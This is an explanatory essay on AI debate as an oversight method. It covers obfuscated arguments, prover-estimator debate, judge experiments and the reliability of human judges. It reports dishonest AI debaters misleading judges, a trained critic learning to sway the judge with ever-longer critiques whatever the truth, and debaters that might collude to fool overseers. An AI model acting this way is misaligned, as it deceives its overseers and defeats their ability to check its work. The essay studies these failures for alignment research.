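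Now suppose the main claim and all 100 subclaims are true, and a dishonest opponent insists that there is a flaw somewhere. The judge again sees a long argument, a critic who can't say what is wrong with it, and a subclaim that turns out to be true. To tell the two situations apart reliably, the judge would have to check nearly all of the subclaims. If the debate continues and every false subclaim splits into another 100 in the same way, an opponent who guesses has one chance in a million of reaching the flaw after three rounds.

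This is an obfuscated argument. A simple example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. The Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that the number is not prime, but it doesn't find the factors, and no fast way to find them is publicly known. A dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into 100 ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but the honest debater has no known fast way to identify it, because repeating that step on smaller and smaller ranges would find the smaller factor.

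In 1998, Carlos Simpson argued that Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem was false but could not point to the faulty step in their proof, which put him in a position similar to the honest debater's.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. To qualify, a judge had to answer five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. In early debates, dishonest debaters could mislead judges by avoiding precise answers or changing what they meant halfway through. Barnes and Christiano then made the rules stricter. For example, an opponent could ask a debater's teammate what an earlier statement meant, and the teammate could see the debate only up to that statement.

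None of the changes to the rules eliminated obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could construct one for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano had written out less than half of two honest arguments, and each already contained around 30 claims. The largest disagreement about any of the final claims was between nearly 100 percent and 96 percent confidence. A judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

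An expert may sense that an argument is suspicious without being able to explain why. Someone who has solved many physics problems can often tell that an approach will get messy, but this is hard to prove to a judge who hasn't.

Barnes and Christiano gave examples instead of win rates and hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so it is unclear how often obfuscated arguments would succeed in practice. Their conclusion is close to the one that Chen and colleagues later reached from theory. If debaters can't be relied on to find flaws, a judge can trust an argument only when a random search would probably find a flaw, either because the argument is short or because its conclusion would be wrong only if it contained many flaws.

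### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, from a 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, avoids the problem by requiring the worker to write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest opponent with a realistic amount of computing power can then find a wrong step and point to it. The judge answers only a fixed number of questions, however long the argument is. Their example is a legal contract, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. They formalized one of their main theorems in Lean.

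This requirement is hard to meet because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out, an argument in steps a person can judge may be far too long to write out, even if the AI system reached its answer quickly. A system that has learned to recognise good timetables from millions of examples might have no short explanation of what it recognises. Debaters can then explore only a small part of the argument, and they can run into obfuscated arguments, as in the earlier kind of debate.

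### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a different way to handle obfuscated arguments, and in 2026 they revised it with three more authors. One debater, Alice (the prover), splits her claim into subclaims that together support it. The other, Bob (the estimator), only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then chooses which subclaim to examine next and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They continue until they reach a question a person can answer.

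Alice earns points when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error, and more if the error is large. Before the last round, the points depend on whether Bob's new probabilities fit his earlier ones. In the last round, they depend on the human judgement.

This shifts the job of finding the flaw from Bob to Alice. In the example with 100 subclaims, Bob can give each a 99 percent chance of being true. Alice has to pick one and show that his estimate is wrong. She will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is only one percentage point too low, so she earns very little. She can't do better because she doesn't know where the flaw is either, although not knowing helped her in ordinary debate.

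Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities at which Alice gains almost nothing, on average, by being dishonest. He may need more computing power than she does, but the amount he needs is related to hers. The proof assumes that each split produces only a few subclaims, because Bob's work grows exponentially with their number. A real debate with 100 subclaims would therefore have to produce them through several smaller splits.

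Bob can use the same tactic against a true claim. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true and Alice knows it. A dishonest Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. If he were right, her conclusion would fail, but the probability he gives for any one subclaim is only one percentage point lower than hers. The protocol can't distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both.

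An honest Alice needs a stable argument to win, meaning one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities change slightly. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most studies support it. To overturn her claim, Bob would have to argue that 50 of the 200 are wrong. If he can't say which, he has to lower his probability for each of the 200 by about 25 percentage points. Alice can gain a lot by correcting an error that large.

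The protocol therefore needs stable arguments to be useful, but not to be safe. Without a stable argument, Alice can't get a true claim accepted, so the overseer loses some good work, but a dishonest Alice still can't profit on average from a false claim. This trade-off seems right for high-stakes decisions, although a protocol that rejected most good work would be of little use.

The proof of the classification is extremely unstable, since a single missing case leaves it incomplete. Group theorists' other evidence for the list was more stable because it didn't depend on any one person's work.

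The definition of stability in the 2025 version of the paper caused an error in its main theorem. The three later authors found the error and fixed it by changing the definition. The incentives may also fail in practice. *When Debate Fails* describes incentive failures in AI agents that Guan and Hou trained to play the prover-estimator game, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

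### What experiments with judges have found

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions were about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In a comparison condition, a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which was false half the time.

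| Judges and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

Debate clearly helped people more than a single adviser did. But 58 percent is low for someone who has just read a debate on the question, since guessing would have been right half the time. The starting scores were low partly because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the judges to begin with a mistaken belief about the general topic. The results for AI judges were mixed, and the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.

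Carro and colleagues also let groups of AI judges discuss their verdicts. In groups made up of one kind of judge, a minority with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one. More varied groups showed the opposite pattern. This is another reason for an overseer to use different kinds of checkers, and perhaps to record their verdicts before they confer.

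According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, debate has helped most reliably when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. The judge can then check quotations, which is much easier than checking arguments. Without this difference in access, debate has not consistently done better than letting the judge answer alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate improved on a single adviser only if the judge was capable enough. The gap in ability between the judge and the debaters also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate, but all four did worse as the overseen system became stronger.

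Most of these experiments tested whether a debate helps a judge choose an answer. The original proposal was to train AI systems through debate, as Kenton and colleagues did. They added a critic to the training described earlier, in which the judge's approval had risen while accuracy fell. The critic argued that each solution was wrong, and the judge read both sides.

With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without it, and then stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without the critic and training on the correct answers. The gain of two percentage points is small, but the stability is more valuable because overseers without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training. When Kenton and colleagues made the judge even weaker, accuracy fell sooner,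 but an extra round of debate offset this.

The critic also learned to sway the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit its critiques to 150 words. In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that the limit may have kept the critic from explaining real flaws. They suspect that strong enough training against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will expose weaknesses in it unless something is added to prevent this.

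### Can the judge be trusted on small questions?

Every version of debate ends with a question that someone must answer correctly. In Ought's experiment with film reviews, people disagreed widely even about single steps. An overseer can deal with random disagreement by asking several people. A shared blind spot is more serious, because a debater trained against many judges may come to benefit from the mistakes most of them make.

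The theory barely covers such mistakes. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the formal work on debate and on robust computations defines a correct answer by human judgements. If nearly everyone would misjudge a certain kind of step, the theorems guarantee that the protocol will efficiently reproduce the misjudgement.

The question also has to be the right one. Debaters may correctly settle whether the budget covers the timetable without showing that the city needs a tram. A Lean proof has a similar problem when its formal statement differs from the intended theorem, but the mismatch is harder to detect in a debate because the question is in ordinary language. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge had to decide only whether the final answer was correct, so a solution that reached the right answer by luck, through bad reasoning, deserved to win. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) warn in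 *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, debaters still have some freedom over what else they lead the judge to believe.

### Will the debaters really oppose each other?

Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that, even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both AI systems try as hard as they can to win. Systems that share a goal of their own could cooperate to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose starting debate training before the systems are inclined to do this, and rewarding them in a way that makes cooperation unattractive. This is a reasonable plan for a new system, but it is much less useful to someone who already suspects the system they have.

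Debaters can also fail to oppose each other even when they aren't colluding. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the solver and the critic were the same model with different instructions. A model that misses a mistake while solving a problem may well miss it again while criticising the solution, and then the judge hears no objection to it. Using another company's model as the critic might help, but probably less than one would hope, since models from different companies also share many mistakes.

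*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists what a developer would need besides debate, including a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and evidence that the system isn't holding back during training. Even with all of these, the sketch covers only low-stakes uses, where no single mistake is a disaster.

### Rivals in mathematics

Mathematicians who criticised a proof had reputations separate from its author's. Scholze and Stix had nothing to gain by protecting Mochizuki's argument, and they would have embarrassed themselves by announcing an error that other experts could see wasn't there. The critic in debate training also has nothing to gain by protecting a solution, but it has no similar reason to avoid false accusations, since it gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. A protocol that also penalised false accusations would be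 closer to mathematics, but somebody would have to identify them.

Nobody had a strong reason to look for flaws in Mason's typescript in 1980, so rivalry protected the classification less than one might expect. Debate could improve on this, because an overseer can assign a critic to every part of the work and reward the critic for each real flaw it finds.

The dispute over the abc conjecture is probably the closest mathematics has come to a debate of this kind. The two sides narrowed their disagreement to the proof of one corollary, but most mathematicians couldn't tell who was right without learning Mochizuki's theory.
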